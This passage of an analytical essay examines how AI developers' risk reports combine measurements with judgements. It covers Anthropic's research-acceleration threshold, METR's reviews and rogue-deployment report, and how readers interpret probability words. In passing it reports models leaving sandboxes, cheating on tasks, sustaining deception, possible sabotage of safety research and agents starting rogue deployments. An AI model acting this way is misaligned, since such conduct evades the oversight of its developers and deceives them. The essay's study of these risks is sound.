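All three models scored well below the 85% mark, which is decent evidence that none of them could replace the researchers. The scores are less reassuring about future models. Model 2 scored 12.5 points more than Mythos 5, and two more gains of that size would take a model past 85%, although scores may not rise in equal steps. But Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's broader index of general capability, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. The scores are counts, while the 85% mark is a judgement about how much of the researchers' work a model must handle before it matters.

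The policy's threshold is also met if progress reaches twice its pace before AI assistance. That pace seems simple to measure. Anthropic tracks its models' benchmark scores on the same index, and estimates of the speed-up grew quickly over a few weeks of autumn 2026. The system card for Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5-fold or more, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's independent assessment, published on November 5, gave 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

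METR estimated that benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR's overall conclusion was "roughly twice", with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. The first range covers statistical error in fitting a trend to the scores, while the second also covers doubts that refitting the trend cannot resolve. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of these doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain in real work, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But progress could also accelerate further as AI takes over more of the research.

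METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold speed-up in informal Slack polls, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company.

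Days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 with its own estimate of 1.88 (interval 1.62 to 2.28) and concluded that using the model did not double the pace of its research. thezvi objects that the company should not have been confident of this. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more, so the data could not rule out a doubling.

Part of this disagreement depends on what the threshold counts. If it counts all acceleration, 32 in 100 is far too high for anyone to claim that the company is below it. If it counts only what AI contributed, the picture changes. Taking METR's 80% at face value, AI's share of a 1.88-fold pace is

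1 + 0.8 × 0.88 ≈ 1.70

and the total would have to reach 2.25 before AI alone had doubled the pace (1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2). That is almost at the top of Anthropic's interval, so few of the 100 refits can have reached it. On this reading the company's conclusion is defensible, but it depends heavily on the 80%, which is itself a credence. If AI were responsible for all of the acceleration, the 32 would apply again.

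The day after the release, Anthropic announced in its filing to sell shares that it had met the threshold after all. Its policy applies when the company will "observe or expect" the specified acceleration. Although the threshold had seemed to depend on measurement, Anthropic based its decision on a credence about what to expect from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

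A good argument for writing a threshold this way is that a rule requiring a measured doubling would take effect late. Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had sometimes recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check an expectation, or tell why the company formed it that week and not in August.

### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports five times, and each time it accepted the level of risk while finding fault with some of the support.

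METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and an internal review both endorsed Anthropic's verdict but questioned some of its arguments and evidence. METR considered the process a step towards rigorous outside scrutiny, but warned that it would not work if a developer tried to manipulate it.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6. METR accepted that the risk was low, but thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment and that some misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected. METR could draw on its own measurements of how long a task the model can complete, though it had not made them for this review.

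In its May review of what Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) said about automated research, METR accepted the company's conclusion but not the evidence published for it. METR explains that readers could not have checked the claim because the report relied substantially on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of them. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, so its agreement was partly based on evidence that the public lacks.

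In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's argument about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

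There is agreement here that the risk is low, but not about why, and the reason should matter more than the rating to a company planning its next model. If the risk is low because the models are well aligned, it may stay low as they become more capable, but if it is low because they aren't capable enough, the rating will eventually stop being valid. AI progress was accelerating at the time, which would bring that point closer.

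The fifth review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November with the acceleration assessment. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and that the August report had understated the acceleration. These views are compatible because crossing such a threshold is a reason for more caution but does not make a catastrophe likely.

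The five agreements between Anthropic and the outside reviewers are weaker confirmation than they would be if the reviewers had used separate evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so if the company's tests had missed something, the reviewers would probably have missed it too. Agreement among ten experts who have all read the same system card is weaker for the same reason. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, although it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

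The November assessment had much better access. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with internal data and interviews. But Anthropic's redactions left readers with much less information. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the redactions especially frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

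McCandlish's reason may be a good one, but it leaves the public with a credence instead of a measurement. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 was published without the evidence on whether anything would slow the acceleration, so readers have to take METR's word that it saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months. METR's understanding of that question changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in its answer.

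Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that outside evaluators should aim to let readers form their own view from the evidence. She works at METR but gives her own views in the paper. She thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, so auditing them is premature, and the greater need is for far more concrete evidence. She adds that publishing evidence lets outsiders judge the evaluators, who could otherwise be too friendly to a company without anyone noticing. Her point about vague claims seems right for a word like "low", because an auditor can confirm that Mythos 5.2 left its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios but has nothing to check "low" against.

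### Other developers' reports and METR's own

Other reports combine counts and credences differently. In 2025, OpenAI assigned ChatGPT agent to a capability category, which determined the safeguards, without estimating total harm. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro made the narrower claim that the model is unable to do certain things.

DeepMind's approach stays closest to the test results, because a failed task can directly support a claim of inability. It also goes out of date soonest, because the company needs a different argument once a model passes the tests. Anthropic's approach can still hold after a model passes, since the verdict can rest on alignment and safeguards instead, but counts offer the least support for those parts.

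METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers agents inside four companies between February 16 and March 16, 2026. It assesses whether they could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without their developer's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-written summary, the report's central finding is that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it very robust.

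| Report | Subject of the verdict | Form of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Capability in biology and chemistry | A category, "High", as a precaution |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ability to cause severe harm in secret | A claim that the model lacks it |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Expected catastrophic harm | A word, "low" |
| METR, February to March 2026 | Ability and opportunity to start a rogue deployment | "Plausibly" for a small one, not for a robust one |

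METR's conclusion is easier to connect to counts than Anthropic's. In the summary, METR cites 44 documented incidents of misalignment, which concern motive, and reports that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. METR (2026) also judged that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the systems that monitor them, which concerns opportunity. A reader who doubts the conclusion can therefore look for the specific finding or judgment that is wrong.

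But "plausibly" is as vague as "cannot rule out", and the report does not multiply its three parts into a probability. It also leaves out what the summary calls indirect undermining of human control, in which agents weaken oversight without going rogue. That includes quietly doing poor work on safety research, the first of Anthropic's eight routes. Anthropic's verdict of "low" covers that route but METR's finding does not, so the two can't be ranked, even where they describe the same company's models in the same month.

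## How mixed estimates mislead readers, and whether reports should give numbers

Readers can see that words like "low" and "plausibly" express a judgement, even though they are vague. A percentage looks the same whether it comes from a count or an opinion, so a report that mixes the two can mislead in ways that words can't. The following paragraph, from an invented risk report, contains six errors.

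> Our new model complied with 2.0% of harmful hacking requests, down from 8.0% for its predecessor, so the risk of misuse has fallen by 75%. The chance of a misuse incident is now 2.0%. The model cannot write exploits for industrial controllers, having succeeded in 0 of 300 attempts. Experts put the probability that a criminal group will try to use it against a power company next year at 15.00%, so the measured risk that such a group gets its help is 0.30%. The probability of a major blackout is 4%.

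The new model complied with six of 300 test requests, and the old one with 24 of 300 similar requests. Five experts put the chance that a criminal group would try at 2%, 5%, 15%, 20% and 33%. The 4% is their median answer to a different question, which the paragraph leaves out.

### Six errors and their corrections

The 2.0% is the share of test requests that the model answered, and the paragraph presents it as the chance of an incident. To estimate that chance, a reader also needs to know how many such requests people will send and how often an answer leads to damage. If one answer in 10,000 leads to damage, the same 2.0% gives a 0.2% chance of an incident in a year with 1,000 requests and an 86% chance in a year with a million.

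The claim that risk has fallen by 75% holds only for an attacker who makes a single request. The table shows what happens if attackers keep trying, assuming each request has the same independent chance of an answer.

| Requests the attacker makes | Chance of at least one answer, old model | Chance of at least one answer, new model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 75% |
| 10 | 57% | 18% | 68% |
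| 50 | 98% | 64% | 35% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 98% | 2% |

The risk could even have risen. If an answer from the old model gave an attacker a 5% chance of doing damage, and one from the more capable new model gives 20%, the overall chance of damage for someone who makes 50 requests rises from about 5% to 13%. Anthropic had reason not to lower its rating when the rate at which its model reached outside the sandbox fell thirteenfold. The 75% fall on the test is also uncertain, because counts of 24 and 6 give a 95% interval of about 40% to 90%.

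Claiming that a model "cannot write exploits" because it wrote none in testing treats a count of zero as a rate of zero. If a model fails all 300 independent attempts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on its success rate. At a 1% rate, a group that made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one working exploit.

The 15.00% figure is the average of five experts' answers, which ranged from 2% to 33%, but its decimals suggest a measurement to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point. If the most worried expert had said 40% instead of 33%, the average would be 16.4%, and if that expert had missed the meeting, it would be 10.5%. A report could instead write "about 15%, with answers from 2% to 33%". The decimal in the measured rate isn't justified either, since the interval for six in 300 runs from 0.7% to 4.3%.

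The paragraph's "measured risk" of 0.30% is the 2.0% multiplied by the 15%. Nobody measured the 15%, so the product is not a measurement. Multiplying the low ends of both ranges gives about 0.015%, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.4%, roughly a hundred times as much. The credence contributes a factor of about 16 to that spread and the count a factor of about six, so a larger test would reduce only the smaller factor. The calculation also assumes that the group makes exactly one request. With 50 requests, the product is 15% × 64%, or nearly 10%.

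The 4% has lost its condition. The question was how likely a blackout affecting at least a million people would be if a criminal group had a working exploit and used it. The overall probability through this route also depends on whether a group tries and whether it gets an exploit. If the evaluators think that a group that tries has a 5% chance of getting one from the model, the figure is

0.15 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.0003

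That is 0.03%, and the printed figure is 133 times as high. This error is especially easy to make with expert studies, because organisers often ask conditional questions and a headline has room for only one number.

"Misuse incident" and "major blackout" also need definitions, since the same data can produce very different rates. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* gives an example in which a language model ranked equally qualified job applicants. The model treated white and Black men unfairly in 55% of cases if unfairness means that one group's selection rate is below 80% of the other's, but in 21% if the limit is two-thirds. Each figure has a sampling error of about one percentage point, far less than the 34-point difference between the definitions. The paper also examined 28 sets of published results on AI hiring tools and found that 21 gave no measure of variability,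 so readers could not have corrected them as above.

### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

A writer could avoid false precision by using words, but readers then have to guess the number. In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shocked the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

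The board had agreed on a vague phrase without noticing that its members disagreed about the estimate. This seems worse than a reader misunderstanding the phrase, because the board was supposed to resolve such disagreements. A company's risk team could easily make the same mistake with the word "low".

Kent and a colleague drew up a scale to fix the problem. Their first version had 11 terms, but they decided the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and cut it to five.

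| Term | Intended probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Some of Kent's colleagues liked the chart, others laughed at it, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a CIA survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

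The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, did adopt an official scale. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether it worked. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the report's writers intended, and the lowest and highest probabilities they thought consistent with the sentence. One group saw only the words, a second could consult the official table at any time, and two more groups saw a numerical range beside each word.

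The official meaning of "very unlikely" is a probability under 10%. Only 5% of readers who saw the words alone, and 8% of those who had the table, gave a range entirely under 10%. In both groups, about half put even their lowest figure above 10%. The wording of the sentences may partly explain this. The researchers had reworded some of them to get enough negative terms, so readers had to work out what it means for heat waves to be "very unlikely" to "not continue to become more frequent". Someone who lost track of the double negative would have answered with a high number.

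But the general pattern has held up in later studies. According to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), the public took "very unlikely" to mean 41% on average. Budescu and others repeated the experiment in about two dozen countries, and Fordham University, where he works, reports that most people read "very likely" as about 70% when the panel meant over 90%. People read extreme words as closer to the middle of the scale than intended. Adding numbers to the words doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

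Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, compared different ways of supplying the numbers. They gave 924 people eight statements from American intelligence reports and measured how much each person's range for a probability word overlapped with the official range. For instance, if someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

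| How people saw the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| Through a link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| By hovering over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

A glossary at the back of a risk report would probably do little good. In a study by Wintle and colleagues, fewer than half the people given a link to one opened it. Putting numerical ranges in brackets beside the words worked much better. People also disagreed more about the meaning of negative words. Their best estimates had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for AI reports because they mostly describe events their writers don't expect to happen.

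Estimates of AI catastrophes also require much smaller probabilities than most of these scales can express. Kent's scale stops at about 2%, and the IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything under 1%. The European Commission's scale for drug side effects goes lower, using "rare" for a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how patients and other laypeople understand verbal probabilities. On average, they took "rare" to mean 10%, at least a hundred times too high, and individual answers ranged from 0% to 80%. In two studies with 1,053 participants, about 70% misread the Commission's terms.

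Some people make the opposite mistake. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people asked to pick an outcome that fitted the word "unlikely" most often chose one that nobody had ever observed. The results may differ because these people were choosing an outcome for the word instead of giving it a number. "Unlikely (20% chance)" still led people towards such extreme outcomes, while the errors for "20% chance (unlikely)" were spread fairly evenly in both directions. A report that uses both a word and a number should therefore put the number first.

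Official scales also sometimes define the same term differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three scales, in which "likely" means 66% to 90% for the food safety authority, 66% to 100% for the IPCC and 60% to 90% for NATO. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews in which each person used a term fairly consistently but differed a lot from other people. Some studies, however, found that context also changes how a person reads a term. So a change from "very low" to "low" by the same team may be informative, but two companies that both write "low" may mean quite different things.

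Most of these experiments tested how the public interprets single likelihood words, and specialists may interpret reports in their own field more accurately. But "low risk" is more ambiguous than "unlikely" because it covers both the probability and the severity of harm.

### The case for publishing a probability

In May 2026, a critic complained that METR's wording could hide the difference between a 0.01% risk and a 1% risk. For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, those risks amount to 100 and 10,000 expected deaths. METR also wrote that more robust rogue deployments would become "substantially more plausible in the coming months". That description would fit a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 20% to 60%, and a company ought to respond very differently to each.

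If METR doesn't know whether a given risk is 0.01% or 1%, it could reasonably object that printing either number would be pretending to know, since people's answers about tiny probabilities depend so much on how the question is asked. It could still publish the range from 0.01% to 1%. Readers would then know that the evaluators don't believe the risk is 5%, which they can't tell from the word "low".

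When the evidence doesn't support even a range of odds, Kent wanted analysts to write only that something is "possible", without adding "serious" or "distinct". Readers would then know to prepare for it and would not mistake the word for an estimate. By this rule, "plausibly" is acceptable if METR has no odds in mind, but "substantially more plausible" is not, because it compares two likelihoods. Kent also warned that "possible" stops being useful when analysts use it for everything.

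The history of nuclear safety gives the best argument for publishing numbers that everyone knows are rough. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* recounts that in 1966 experts realised a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers meant to contain it. Regulators then had to argue that a severe accident was improbable enough, rather than impossible, and for that they needed probabilities. Before the first big American study, one adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the study when it came out in 1975, and the regulator rejected part of it in 1979. But they could challenge particular data and assumptions because the study had stated them. AI companies faced a problem like the regulators' when their models began to pass the tests that had served as proof that they lacked dangerous capabilities.

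This history supports publishing the calculation, though not necessarily a number on its own. People outside the company can't audit "the risk is 0.03%" any more easily than "the risk is low" if they don't know where the 0.03% came from.

People often avoid numbers for fear of looking too scientific. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in which a Canadian intelligence unit added numbers to its forecasts between 2004 and 2011, such as "very unlikely (1/10)" for a war. Staff resisted at first because readers might think that someone had calculated the figures, but they got used to it. The unit's head reported that the numbers drew more attention to the judgements and made uncertainty more transparent. He was promoting the scheme, so this is weak evidence. A scale in tenths would also be far too coarse for the probabilities of catastrophes. Patients seem to want numbers. In 10 of the 12 samples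 that Andreadis and colleagues found, most people preferred numbers, with or without words.

### Lohn's alternatives to probability

People in AI circles use "p(doom)" for someone's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that one probability is the wrong format for such a question because it mixes randomness with ignorance. He cites a study in which models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and another in which they recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Both rates describe randomness in a test, but they don't reduce our ignorance of how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would defer to a machine.

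Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates his alternative with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The other three are unknown.

| Measure | What it counts | Value for a star |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Evidence in favour | 1/6, since one side certainly has a star |
| Plausibility | Everything the evidence doesn't rule out | 4/6, since only two sides are certainly blank |
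| Probability | Share of stars among the sides you have seen | 1/3 |

Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. To get a probability, he leaves ignorance out and calculates

p = C ÷ (C + N)

For the die, the three numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives p = 1/3.

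An expert who says 25% could be assigning 0.25 to the event happening, 0.75 to it not happening and 0 to what they don't know, which amounts to claiming to know everything relevant. Another could reach the same 25% from 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which amounts to admitting near-total ignorance. A policymaker should treat these two experts very differently, but can't tell them apart from a single probability. Lohn applies this to a study in which one group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%. Both groups could have the same Belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics assigned 0.4995 to no catastrophe and the worried group assigned only 0.0015 to no catastrophe. They would then agree about the evidence for a catastrophe, but disagree about the evidence against one and about how much they don't know.

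He makes the modest proposal that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This seems clearly worth doing. It would have helped to explain "we cannot rule it out", the phrase behind several decisions on safeguards. The phrase means that Plausibility is above zero, but doesn't specify Belief.

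The arithmetic is harder to defend, because nothing in the evidence favours one way of treating ignorance over another. For the expert who is 99.6% ignorant, leaving the ignorance out gives 25%, while splitting it evenly between the two outcomes would give 49.9%.

Combining experts' estimates requires further choices. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each assigns all remaining weight to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the rest, so Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 0.042.

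| What the experts think about the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| They are certain of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| They are certain of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As above, but an analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As above, but an analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

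The same two statements, 15% and 20%, lead to a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. The rules in the table also assume the experts have independent evidence. If the experts have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a version of the logarithmic pool, which gives a Belief of 0.052 in the 30% case.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that the inputs are still attempts to quantify something unknowable. Analysts also have less practice with Belief than with probability. He defends the approach mainly as a better way to think and communicate about risk, and doesn't claim it is more accurate.

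Supporters of probability can answer much of this well. Ana's table of possible success rates already separated the randomness of each attempt from her ignorance of the true rate. Lohn objects that spreading credence like this forces people to invent structure they can't justify, such as a bell curve. That is true, but a decision needs some structure. A company that will delay a release if the risk is above 1% can't apply that rule to a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% until somebody decides how to act on the gap. Decision-makers who always acted on Plausibility would stop nearly every new technology, but they would allow anything that has never gone wrong before if they always acted on Belief.

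### The objection to headline numbers

In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two writers who claim no expertise in AI are sceptical of p(doom) altogether, drawing on their experience with predictions of environmental collapse. They advise examining the pathways to a catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise" claims. When people do this, they argue, new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, with remedies that are more readily available and less sweeping.

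One of the essay's examples shows how much a headline probability depends on the event it describes. In a 2025 study, RAND ruled out human extinction through an AI-caused nuclear war because the world doesn't have enough working warheads, but such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people. A reader who saw only a very low probability of extinction from such a war might conclude that nuclear weapons were a minor part of the problem.

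The advice to examine pathways is sound, but it supports giving a number at each step more than it supports giving none. SaferAI's cyberattack models and GovAI's study of worms both start from pathways, and their probabilities let readers see which step matters most. A government that can fund only one precaution needs figures to compare a frightening but unlikely pathway with a mundane but likely one. A fair reply is that most people who quote a p(doom) have done no such work, and that their figure draws attention away from the steps where something could be done.

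The essay is weaker on the evidence from incidents. It argues that every well-known case involved models in training or in tests built to push their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products with reasonable safeguards. Even if that is true, a report of zero incidents should also give the number of opportunities for one and the chance that someone would have noticed it. Anthropic discovered break-ins by its own models only when it reviewed old transcripts.

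### Strength-of-knowledge labels

Risk scientists have a simpler way to show how well supported a probability is. They label the knowledge behind it strong, moderate or weak. Under criteria that Flage and Aven proposed in 2009, knowledge is strong if all four conditions hold: the assumptions are reasonable, there are plenty of reliable data, experts agree, and people understand the processes involved.

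*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* stresses that the label does not grade the quality of the work. A careful, open study of a subject with hardly any data gets "weak", while a sloppy study with plenty of data might get a better label. The label is meant to help whoever has to make a decision. If a 1% risk estimate rests on strong knowledge, they should decide now, but if the knowledge is weak, it may be worth gathering more evidence first.

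METR did something similar when it accepted Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research but not the published evidence for it. With a single combined rating, METR would have had to either endorse Anthropic's argument or overstate the risk. Anthropic moved to "low" in August 2026 because it had become less sure of its argument. It could instead have kept "very low" and lowered the label.

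People may also interpret these labels differently, disagreeing as much about "weak" as they do about "unlikely". And "weak" doesn't indicate how far the estimate might move, or in which direction. New evidence can lower an estimate of 0.03% by at most 0.03 percentage points, but could raise it by much more. A report should therefore print a range next to the label and name the assumption most likely to be wrong.

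### The paragraph rewritten

The invented paragraph left out two details that its authors would need to rewrite it. The 300 exploit attempts were ten at each of 30 tasks, with the safeguards off. The experts' answers to the blackout question ranged from 1% to 10%. The authors would also have to admit that the 5% chance of getting an exploit is their own estimate, and that they would accept any figure from 1% to 20%.

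> **Test results.** With its normal safeguards on, the new model complied with 6 of 300 harmful hacking requests, each sent once (2%; 95% interval 0.7% to 4.3%). Its predecessor complied with 24 of 300 similar requests (8%; interval 5% to 12%). For an attacker who makes 50 requests, this would cut the chance of at least one answer from 98% to 64%, if requests are independent and equally likely to succeed. With safeguards off, the model wrote no working exploit for an industrial controller in 300 attempts, ten at each of 30 tasks. This result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.4% on such tasks, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task. **Judgements.** We asked five outside experts how likely it is that a criminal group will try to use this model against a power company next year. They answered 2%, 5%, 15%, 20% and 33% (median 15%). We put the chance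 that such a group would get a working exploit from the model at 5% (range 1% to 20%). If a group used a working exploit, the experts' median probability of a blackout affecting at least a million people was 4% (range 1% to 10%). **Combined estimate.** Multiplying the three middle figures gives a probability of about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,300, that the model will contribute to such a blackout next year. Using the low end of every range gives 1 in 500,000, and using the high end gives 1 in 150. This estimate is a judgement, not a measurement, and the knowledge behind it is weak, mainly because we have no data on how often a group would get a working exploit with the model's help. We have not estimated the risk from other kinds of attacker or to other targets.
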